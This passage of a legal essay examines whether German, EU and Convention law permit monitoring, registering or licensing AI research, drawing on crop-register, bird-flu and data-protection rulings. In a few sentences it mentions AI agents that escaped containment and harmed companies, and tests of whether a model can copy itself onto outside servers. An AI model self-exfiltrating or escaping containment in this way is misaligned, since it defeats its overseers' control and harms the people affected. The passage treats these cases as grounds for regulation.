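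The court also explained how to resolve such conflicts. Suppose a federal law ordered every university group working on training methods to let an agency's software read its code. A German court would probably reason in four steps:

1. The group's experiments are science, because they are planned and aim at knowledge. Usefulness to industry does not change that.
2. The law influences the research, at least if an alert can lead to questions, delays or penalties.
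3. The government must name a constitutional value on the other side. The protection of life is the obvious one. Preserving German industry's lead in AI would not qualify, and neither would a treaty obligation by itself, since a treaty ranks as an ordinary statute.
4. The court weighs the two. Neither has automatic priority, so it asks how probable and how grave the danger is, how much the scanning disrupts research, and whether a different design would leave more room for both. The limit must also rest on a statute, although the constitution is the source of the conflict.

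Courts can find that other interests outweigh academic freedom. Gerd Lüdemann, a professor of the New Testament at Göttingen, publicly renounced Christianity, and his university moved him to a subject outside the training of clergy. In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the move, giving priority to the churches' right to govern themselves and to the faculty's ability to train ministers. The court also gave weight to the fact that Lüdemann remained a professor and could continue his research.

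| | Charter | Convention | Basic Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Article 13 names scientific research and academic freedom | No mention; Article 10 protects expression | Article 5(3) names research and teaching |
| Reasons that can justify a limit | Any public interest the EU recognises, or the rights of others | The aims listed in Article 10, such as public safety | Only another constitutional value |
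| Protection of universities as institutions | Yes, since *Commission v Hungary* | Little developed | Yes, including state universities |

The German standard gives researchers the most protection, but the Charter would replace it if an EU regulation fully determined how states must monitor AI research. Protecting life would satisfy either standard. The choice of standard would matter for monitoring that also served weaker aims, such as protecting trade secrets from foreign competitors.

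### Who counts as a researcher?

The German definition depends on the activity and does not mention an employer or a degree. It plainly covers professors, doctoral students and staff of public institutes. Paulus (2017), also a judge of the court at the time, concludes from the 1973 judgment that scientists have a claim to self-determination in the core of their work even without a university post.

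Company scientists are a harder case because their employer may tell them what to work on, though German commentators generally accept that industrial research can qualify for protection. Article 5(3) is directed against the state, so a manager's instructions do not entitle an agency to add its own, although a government could argue that people who cannot choose their questions have little freedom to lose. The company can probably also invoke the right when it organises research. But much of the work in an AI laboratory is not science in the court's sense. An engineer who keeps a cluster running or adapts a model for a customer is not trying to find out anything new, and would have to rely on occupational freedom and privacy.

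An independent programmer could qualify for academic freedom by testing an idea systematically, for example by training small models with and without a change and recording the results. Someone who adjusted settings until a program worked probably would not. In a 1994 case about a book denying Germany's responsibility for the Second World War, the court held that a work loses protection only if it systematically fails to meet scientific standards, so one-sidedness and gaps do not disqualify it.

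EU law is less settled. The first half of Article 13 protects research without specifying whose, but the Hungarian case concerned universities. A company could also invoke the freedom to conduct a business under Article 16, which the Court of Justice found Hungary had also violated. Officials are disputing what "scientific research" should mean in the GDPR. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) argues that the definition should depend on the nature and methods of the work rather than its expected contribution to innovation. Under that definition, an AI experiment with no foreseeable use could count as scientific research, whether at a company or elsewhere.

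Academic freedom therefore protects universities best, although the largest training runs take place in companies. A government could avoid the difficulty by exempting universities, but much of the work that worries advocates of monitoring would then go uninspected, because many university groups have enough chips for the small experiments on Barnett's list.

### Does dangerous work lose its protection?

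The German Constitutional Court has applied Article 5(3) to dangerous research. The Hessian law dealt expressly with results that could endanger life, and the judges still treated the scientists who produced them as protected. They considered the danger when weighing scientific freedom against other interests, as the court did when it reviewed genetic engineering in 2010. If dangerous research did not count as science, a government could monitor it without having to justify the monitoring under Article 5(3), and parliament could narrow the right by restricting more techniques.

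Some conduct falls outside the right. *Freedom of Scientific Research and its Restrictions in German Constitutional Law* argues that the idea of science has an ethical side, so forgery, manipulation and plagiarism are not protected. Conduct that violates other people's rights may also be excluded. In 1984 a committee of the Constitutional Court held that artistic freedom did not entitle the graffiti artist Harald Naegeli to spray other people's buildings, and some lawyers apply the same reasoning to research. An experimenter who released an AI agent to break into strangers' computers could hardly claim that this was protected research. But trying to make training cheaper on one's own machines violates nobody's rights, even if the result is alarming.

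The better view is that academic freedom still protects dangerous AI research, but that this protection carries less weight as the danger becomes more concrete. A small experiment on how models learn might contribute to a catastrophe only after many further steps by other people, so the state would need strong reasons to intrude on it. Testing whether a very capable model can copy itself onto outside servers is much more directly connected to the harm, so the state could more easily justify close supervision. The Court of Justice would probably reach a similar result by assessing proportionality, though it has not decided such a case.

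### Does monitoring leave researchers free?

Supporters of monitoring can argue that academic freedom is irrelevant. An agency that counts chips or scans code does not choose anyone's research question, forbid a method or rewrite a conclusion. Universities already accept financial audits, radiation inspections and rules on animal experiments. If the constitution allows a duty to report dangerous results, as in Hesse, it should allow the state to check that people comply.

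The argument works for some monitoring methods, such as recording how many hours a university cluster ran, which hardly influences what anyone does with it. But the Hessian scientists in the 1978 decision decided for themselves which results were dangerous and reported them to a body inside the university, and nobody read their notebooks. The decision is therefore good authority for requiring AI researchers to report a dangerous discovery, but much weaker authority for continuous scanning by the state.

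The argument also overlooks how monitoring affects choices that remain formally free. A doctoral student might have to choose between studying training efficiency, which brings scanning software and interviews with foreign officials, and medical images, which bring neither. Many would choose medical images. A government could reply that it wants fewer people to work on training efficiency, and a valid law that bans a technique is meant to deter people from using it. The constitutional harm is that monitoring also deters people from related lawful work. MIRI's draft treaty would reach such work because it also covers researchers in "adjacent areas". Some of them would be safety researchers, who must sometimes build a small version of a dangerous capability to learn how to control it.

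It is uncertain how strong the deterrent would be. Some evidence comes from American research on dangerous germs, for which the United States introduced background checks and stricter controls after 2001. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examined publications on anthrax and Ebola. The numbers of papers and authors grew, but authors left the field faster than in a comparison field, and the number of papers per million dollars of funding fell to between a half and a fifth of its former level. Government funding rose steeply in those years, which may have hidden some of the deterrent effect. AI researchers could also move to unmonitored fields or countries more easily than scientists who need a high-security laboratory.

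### Unpublished work

Researchers commonly keep ideas to themselves until they have tested them. An agency that read code and drafts would see failed experiments, half-formed hypotheses and the plans of rival groups. The 1973 judgment left decisions about publishing results to the scientist, which suggests that forcing scientists to disclose work early is an interference even if the agency tells no one else.

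The German Constitutional Court addressed confidentiality more directly in September 2023. Researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg had interviewed prisoners about Islamist radicalisation and promised them confidentiality. A Munich court ordered the seizure of one prisoner's interview for a criminal case. The Constitutional Court dismissed the complaint on procedural grounds but expressed serious doubts about the seizure. It said that academic freedom covers the confidentiality of research data because some research is impossible without it. It also noted that the state needs such research to prevent crime.

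Most AI experiments involve no confidential informant, so the reasoning applies fully only to some projects, such as interviews with whistleblowers or studies of how volunteers use a model. The interest in keeping ordinary code secret is closer to a company's interest in its trade secrets, and similar safeguards would protect it fairly well.

The Strasbourg Court gives researchers less control over their material. Christopher Gillberg, a Swedish professor who studied hyperactive children, had promised the families confidentiality. When Swedish courts ordered his university to let two other researchers see the files, he refused, and received a suspended sentence and a fine. In *Gillberg v. Sweden* (2012), the Grand Chamber held that freedom of expression gave him no right of his own to withhold material that belonged to the university. The case concerned court-ordered access by other researchers,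 but it would still help a government answer a professor who refused to open a research group's files when the university had agreed.

### University self-government

Who does the monitoring matters too. According to the published extract, *Der Streit um Mitbestimmung und Gruppenuniversität* (1973), the 1973 judgment requires that professors have a decisive influence on decisions that directly concern research. On teaching matters, more than half the votes was enough. In its 2014 decision on Hannover's medical school, the court extended this protection to management and objected to the academic senate's weak position. It reasoned that the more power a law moves from the academics' own body to the university's leadership, the more say that body must have over the leaders and their decisions.

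A law might make the university president responsible for approving software on laboratory computers, receiving alerts and suspending projects. The Hannover reasoning would require the senate to have a real part in those decisions, or in choosing and removing the president. If a state agency decided instead, the law would bypass self-government altogether and need a stronger justification. The Hannover judges also said that lawmakers must consider patients' health alongside academic freedom, so safety can shape how a university is organised.

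A workable arrangement might let a committee of academics examine the alerts first and pass on only those that meet a written test. This would protect unpublished work and draw on people who understand the code. But colleagues may be slow to report each other, so an outside inspector would need to check a sample of the dismissed alerts. A court would have to accept the inspector's check if the government could show that committees missed serious violations.

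### The European Research Area Act

The EU is considering a detailed law on these questions. According to Mugur (2026, *Comisia Europeană propune Actul privind Spațiul European de Cercetare (ERA Act)*), the European Commission adopted its proposal for a European Research Area Act on 2 December 2026. The act would be a regulation, so it would apply directly in every member state. Its main aim is to let researchers, knowledge and technology move freely within the EU.

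*The EU's ERA Act will protect research freedom* (Maassen and Palmowski, 2026) describes what the proposed Act means by freedom of research. Researchers could formulate their own questions, develop their own methods and draw conclusions that public authorities dislike. They could choose the form, medium and timing of publication, subject to lawful agreements with their funders. Authorities could not require "political or ideological approval" of research questions or punish researchers for lawful public statements about their research. States could restrict institutions' autonomy only where necessary in the public interest, and institutions could not use that autonomy to undermine their own academics.

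In its March 2026 resolution, *Upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act* (2026), the European Parliament asked for a separate law on the freedom of scientific research, with its own legal basis, minimum standards for researchers' rights and effective monitoring of states' compliance. It adopted the resolution by 399 votes to 78, with 69 abstentions. The Commission instead put the safeguards into the general act.

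The proposal would strengthen an objection to reading unpublished work, because it would make the choice of when to publish an express right. It would help less in challenging a ban and the checks that enforce it, because an agency would say its decisions rest on safety, not politics or ideology, and a researcher using a forbidden method could not easily claim that the research was lawful. Critics could reply that a government can present a political aim as a safety concern, so a court should examine the evidence behind each restriction.

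Company scientists have the most reason to watch the negotiations over the planned act. Under a paper circulated by the Council of the EU (2025), the act would have covered researchers whatever their contract, and "possibly also private-sector R&D". In a January 2024 resolution, Parliament recommended that EU law define researchers broadly, while balancing their freedom against competitive advantage and intellectual property. If the final text excluded companies, an engineer at a commercial AI laboratory would gain nothing from it.

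Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree before the act becomes law. EU-LIFE's *ERA Act proposal* (2026), a statement from an alliance of research institutes, treats the text as a starting point. Once in force, the act would override conflicting national monitoring laws. But the EU legislature could make an exception for AI in a later regulation, and researchers would then have to rely on Article 13 of the Charter instead.

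## Could research projects be registered or need approval in advance?

Researchers might object less to monitoring if they filed their own plans and results, as Scher's registration scheme would require. A lighter version would only record that a large project exists, while a stricter one would ban the work until an official approved it. German plant scientists already work under such rules, and the judgment that upheld them is the closest precedent for AI.

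### The register of genetically modified crops

Germany's Genetic Engineering Act requires a permit for releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment. A 2004 reform added a national register of the sites, which EU law also required. Scientists planning a field trial must tell a federal office at least three working days beforehand which organism they will release, what they have changed in it, where and on how large an area, and for how long. Commercial growers must give three months' notice and add their name and address, or risk a fine.

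Anyone can look up the organism, its modified traits and the exact plot online. The office discloses names and addresses only to people who show a justified interest, unless the grower's interest in secrecy outweighs it. It deletes entries after fifteen years.

The government of Saxony-Anhalt, a German state, challenged the reform through the procedure that requires no victim. It argued that publishing the exact location of plots violated data protection because it helped activists destroy crops, and that naming the municipality would be enough. It also argued that the register exposed trade secrets, contrary to occupational freedom. Its research-freedom objection was to the act's broad definitions and a new liability rule. Under that rule, a neighbour whose harvest became unsaleable because of pollen from a trial could claim compensation without proving fault. The state government expected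 this to deter universities from field experiments.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) rejected every objection, but it did consider the register a serious interference with data protection. The public part contains no names, but local people know who farms which field. The register also links the plant to the plot and the person, and anyone who finds an entry online can use it for any purpose, including crime.

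The judges found the interference acceptable for several reasons. Growers prompt it by doing something that can affect other people. A notice takes little effort and concerns only their work, and most people who read an entry cannot tell whose field it is. Naming only the municipality would not have told neighbours enough to plan their own crops. Activists had destroyed fields before the register existed, and the judges left that problem to the police and the criminal law. They found no trade secret in the entries, since crops grow in the open and the modified traits were already public.

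In one short paragraph on research freedom, the judges said that the duty to notify the register affects the conditions of a scientific project but "does not carry great weight". They therefore held that interests with constitutional rank, such as health, property and the natural environment, justified the duty under Article 5(3). The liability rule troubled them more, because the risk of having to pay can influence which questions scientists ask, but they upheld it, even for universities.

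### Caution while the science is unsettled

The Federal Constitutional Court gave parliament broad discretion because nobody yet knew the long-term effects of modified organisms. According to its press release on the judgment, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), the consequences of genetic engineering are extremely difficult or impossible to reverse, so lawmakers have "a particular duty of care" while the science is unsettled. The court also accepted parliament's assumption that modified organisms carry a "basic risk", without requiring empirical proof of how dangerous they were.

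This ruling is compatible with the court's 2006 ruling on the search for terrorist sleepers because the two concern different people. The 2006 ruling required a sufficient probability of harm, even when the feared harm was extreme, but there the police had searched the records of students who had done nothing unusual. The register applies openly to people who choose an activity that may affect others. By analogy, uncertainty about AI could much more easily justify requiring developers to report their large projects than searching for unknown offenders.

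The lawyer Christian Bickenbach criticised the judgment soon afterwards in *Die Freiheit, Wissen zu schaffen zur Minderung der Last des Nichtwissens*. Bickenbach argued that only research can show whether modified plants are harmful, so a law that discourages research preserves the ignorance that is supposed to justify it. Bickenbach also thinks that the state must justify limits on freedom even when it acts as a precaution, and that the phrase "basic risk" raises more questions than it answers. Bickenbach proposed capping the liability of research institutions or letting a fund pay.

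The judges saw part of the problem. They acknowledged that field trials reveal risks, and cited the EU's step-by-step principle, under which scientists relax containment only after the previous step has proved safe enough. Bickenbach's objection is strong against heavy liability or a slow permit procedure, but weak against a requirement to give notice three days before a trial. It would be strongest against an AI law that delayed experiments to test whether a training method is dangerous.

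### Code is not planted in a field

The register covers organisms that leave the laboratory. The closest equivalents in AI are publishing a model's weights and giving an AI agent live access to the internet. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them, just as a farmer cannot recall pollen. The judgment therefore most strongly supports a duty to announce such releases in advance.

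Training a model on closed machines is more like laboratory work, which the Genetic Engineering Act regulates separately in four safety levels. Laboratories at the lowest level need only notify the authorities, while those at the two highest need a permit. A similar graded scheme would suit AI better than a register like the one for fields, but Saxony-Anhalt did not challenge the laboratory rules, so the 2010 judgment did not decide whether they are constitutional.

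A public register would also do less to help people protect themselves in AI than it does in farming. An organic farmer who learns of a trial next door can agree with the grower to sow at different times. People who learn that a company is training a large model can do nothing comparable. The register could still make public debate better informed, which the German court accepted as a legitimate aim in its own right.

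Harm from AI research is also harder to show than harm from modified crops. Pollen crosses fields, and a farmer whose maize contains modified material may have to label it or be unable to sell it. Parliament could cite that economic damage while scientists still disagreed about health. In AI, agents that escaped containment have harmed identifiable companies, which would support a duty to register tests of very capable agents. Small experiments on cheaper training have no such record of harm. A German court might still accept a precaution, since it required no empirical proof in 2010, but probably only a light one.

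Crops are visible from the road, and the trade-secret objection to the crop register failed in 2010 because the information was already public. The objection would be much stronger against a register that described unpublished plans for training methods, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

### A licence to publish bird-flu research

The Netherlands went further than requiring registration when it made a virologist get a licence before publishing a paper. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the best laboratory model for human influenza. An American advisory board feared that terrorists could misuse the findings and at first wanted the journal *Science* to leave out some of the methods.

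According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper but had no law for doing so. They turned to EU export controls on goods and knowledge that could be used to make weapons, and treated sending the manuscript abroad as an export. In a letter that the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, published in February 2012, the Dutch health minister wrote that everyone should have access to publicly funded research results, but that open communication can also spread knowledge to people who would misuse it.

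Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence. Publishing without one could have meant up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, so the team eventually applied. The Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012) records that the responsible state secretary told parliament on 27 April 2012 that the government would grant the licence. The paper appeared that year, and the Erasmus Medical Center sued to overturn the licence requirement.

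A district court ruled for the government in September 2013, citing the international effort to stop the spread of weapons. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, an American news report, reported that similar Dutch studies would then also need a permit. In July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling without deciding the dispute. It held that the centre had no case because it had applied for a licence and received one.

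After three years, it was still unclear whether the government had been entitled to demand the licence, because the export rules exempt basic research and the appeal court did not decide whether Fouchier's work qualified. Fouchier claimed that it did, but at other times he described its aim as preventing bird flu or developing vaccines. Much AI research is equally ambiguous. For example, a study of why models learn faster from some data than from others is basic science, but it can also make the next model cheaper to train.

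The political scientist Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on Dutch biosecurity policy, told Arms Control Law that scientists would now have to sue before applying for a licence, not after. He also found it hard to see how the rule would work, because an article in a Dutch journal formally needs no export licence but reaches the whole world within minutes, and nobody can sensibly license an email or a conference talk.

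Other case law suggests how judges might decide the question the Dutch appeal court avoided. In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), which concerned newspaper reports about a former intelligence officer's memoirs, the Strasbourg court held that the Convention does not forbid states to block publication in advance, but that courts must examine such measures with the greatest care. The German Basic Law bans censorship, which German courts take to mean requiring people to submit work for approval before publication. The ban appears in the paragraph on free expression, and lawyers disagree about whether it also covers science. A law requiring approval for every AI paper would be at serious risk under either text. A power to hold back a few technical details of a specified dangerous method would be easier to defend, especially if a court quickly reviewed each use.

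### Who may read the register?

The EU's highest court has limited who may read registers kept by states. In 2018, to fight money laundering, the EU required member states to let anyone see who really owns a company. Luxembourg put the owners' names, nationalities, countries of residence, months and years of birth and shareholdings online. Owners could ask to have their details hidden only in exceptional cases. One owner objected that publication put their family at risk of kidnapping and blackmail.

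In *WM and Sovim* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU struck down the EU rule that opened registers of owners to everyone. *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), the court's press release on the case, states that the interference was neither limited to what was strictly necessary nor proportionate. An unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's wealth, and could keep and pass on the data. Before 2018, people outside the authorities had needed a legitimate interest to see the register. The European Commission argued that this term was hard to define, but the judges held that the difficulty did not justify opening the register to everyone. They noted that journalists and campaigners against money laundering have a legitimate interest. According to the Slovak lawyer Daniel Zigo, the ruling caused "an immense response" because public registers had been one of the legislation's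 crucial tools. In 2024 the EU went back to requiring a legitimate interest.

The German court accepted informing the public as an independent aim of the crop register, but the Court of Justice held that transparency mainly concerns public bodies and cannot by itself justify publishing data on private people. The Court of Justice was reviewing personal wealth, whereas the German court was reviewing an outdoor activity that can affect neighbours. AI research lies between the two, since it is private work that may affect everybody.

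Leaving names out of a register would not always keep people anonymous. Specialists would recognise the professor behind an entry such as "language-model training, university of a small town". A public entry on a large company that gave the size of its training run but named no staff would reveal little about any individual.

### What the AI Act already requires

The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, because it presumes that such models are among the most powerful and so pose a risk to the whole EU. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Companies can often know this before training ends because they reserve computing power long in advance. The developer may argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite reaching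 the threshold. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classes as posing this risk, while protecting trade secrets.

The duty under the EU AI Act is to notify the Commission, so training may continue while it reads the notice. The act exempts models that developers make and use solely for scientific research. Its general exemption for work done before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

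The exemptions are hard to reconcile with the duty to notify during training. The duty probably applies only to companies that intend to sell the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 support this reading by treating a model's life as beginning with its main training run. A laboratory that never means to release its model would then not have to notify anyone. The act's preamble also suggests that a model used purely for internal processes does not count as on the market, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could therefore use its best model to speed up its own research without notifying anyone, although this is one of the uses that most worry supporters of a halt.

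Amendments to the act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, but as far as the published summaries show, they did not change the notification duty or the research exemptions. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm, mentions neither in its list of the main changes, which include later deadlines for high-risk systems and new rules on registering those systems in an EU database. The database covers products such as software for sorting job applications, with a closed section for uses such as policing and border control, but it does not cover research. The amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

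A member state that required research to be registered on its own initiative would face a further objection, because the EU AI Act's preamble says the act prevents states from restricting the development of AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to. The government could reply that the EU left research outside the act and so left it to the states. Nobody has tested either argument in court, and an EU law requiring registration would avoid the problem.

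### Four designs compared

The precedents suggest that the four designs have different prospects. The precedents in the table are rulings or existing laws, but applying them to AI is an inference.

| Design | What others learn | Closest precedent | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential register of large projects | Officials learn who runs a project, where and how large it is | AI Act notifications; the closed part of the crop register | Setting a threshold that leaves out ordinary research |
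| Public register | Everyone learns the same | The open part of the crop register; against it, *WM and Sovim* | Identifiable people; theft and sabotage |
| Advance filing of research plans | Officials learn what researchers intend to try | Notice of field trials | Unpublished ideas; plans that change daily |
| Approval before work starts | The same, and officials can refuse | Permits for field trials; the H5N1 licence | Delay; officials judging science |

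A confidential register would be the easiest option to defend. It could use the AI Act's threshold but also cover models that a company never intends to sell, which would close the largest gap in the current duty. Entries would need a fixed purpose, a deletion date and the usual limits on sharing. If parliament lowered the threshold to a few dozen chips, a court would ask what danger each university group on the register posed.

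Publishing the same entries would harm a project more than it would harm privacy. A list of sites and chip counts would help thieves find the most valuable models. The German court treated the destruction of crops as a matter for the police, but a stolen model could itself cause the harm that the register is meant to prevent. A state could instead publish totals or delayed entries, and give journalists and researchers more detail on request.

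Filing plans in advance intrudes more because it reveals ideas. A field trial happens once a season, so three days' notice is a small burden, but a group that starts ten AI experiments a week would have to file about 500 notices a year, and many of those experiments would depend on the result of the one before. A workable law would require one notice per research programme, with an update when its purpose or scale changed substantially. Even then, one office would hold the unpublished plans of competing groups, so the law would have to restrict access and punish leaks. Scher's proposal that several employees sign statements of compliance would add a different problem. An employee who had knowingly taken part in forbidden work would have to lie, confess or refuse to sign, and the Court of Justice does not allow authorities to punish people for refusing to incriminate themselves.

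Under an approval system, work is unlawful until an official agrees, so a slow office can stop research without refusing it. European states accept this for some research, such as animal experiments. In 2008 the authorities in Bremen refused to renew the permit of Andreas Kreiter, a neuroscientist who studied the brains of macaques. Kreiter won, but the case lasted until 2014, and he could continue in the meantime only because courts issued interim orders. Without such orders, a six-year delay would end almost any AI project.

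A state can also require approval for researchers instead of projects. In 2025 the Dutch government consulted on a bill to screen people before they work with sensitive technologies at universities and research institutes. Screeners would have to avoid judging applicants by nationality alone, because the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that barring Iranians from certain nuclear courses and facilities was discriminatory.

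An approval law for AI projects would be most likely to be upheld if it covered only a few kinds of experiment, such as testing whether a very capable model can copy itself to outside computers. The statute should set a short deadline and treat a project as approved if no decision is made by then. German administrative law already allows parliament to adopt such a rule. The statute should also specify who decides. After the H5N1 affair, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult throughout a project. The government declined in October 2014 because it thought its own export and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that both offices are part of the government and so not independent. An AI agency that both wrote the list of dangerous experiments and decided on every application would face the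 same objection.
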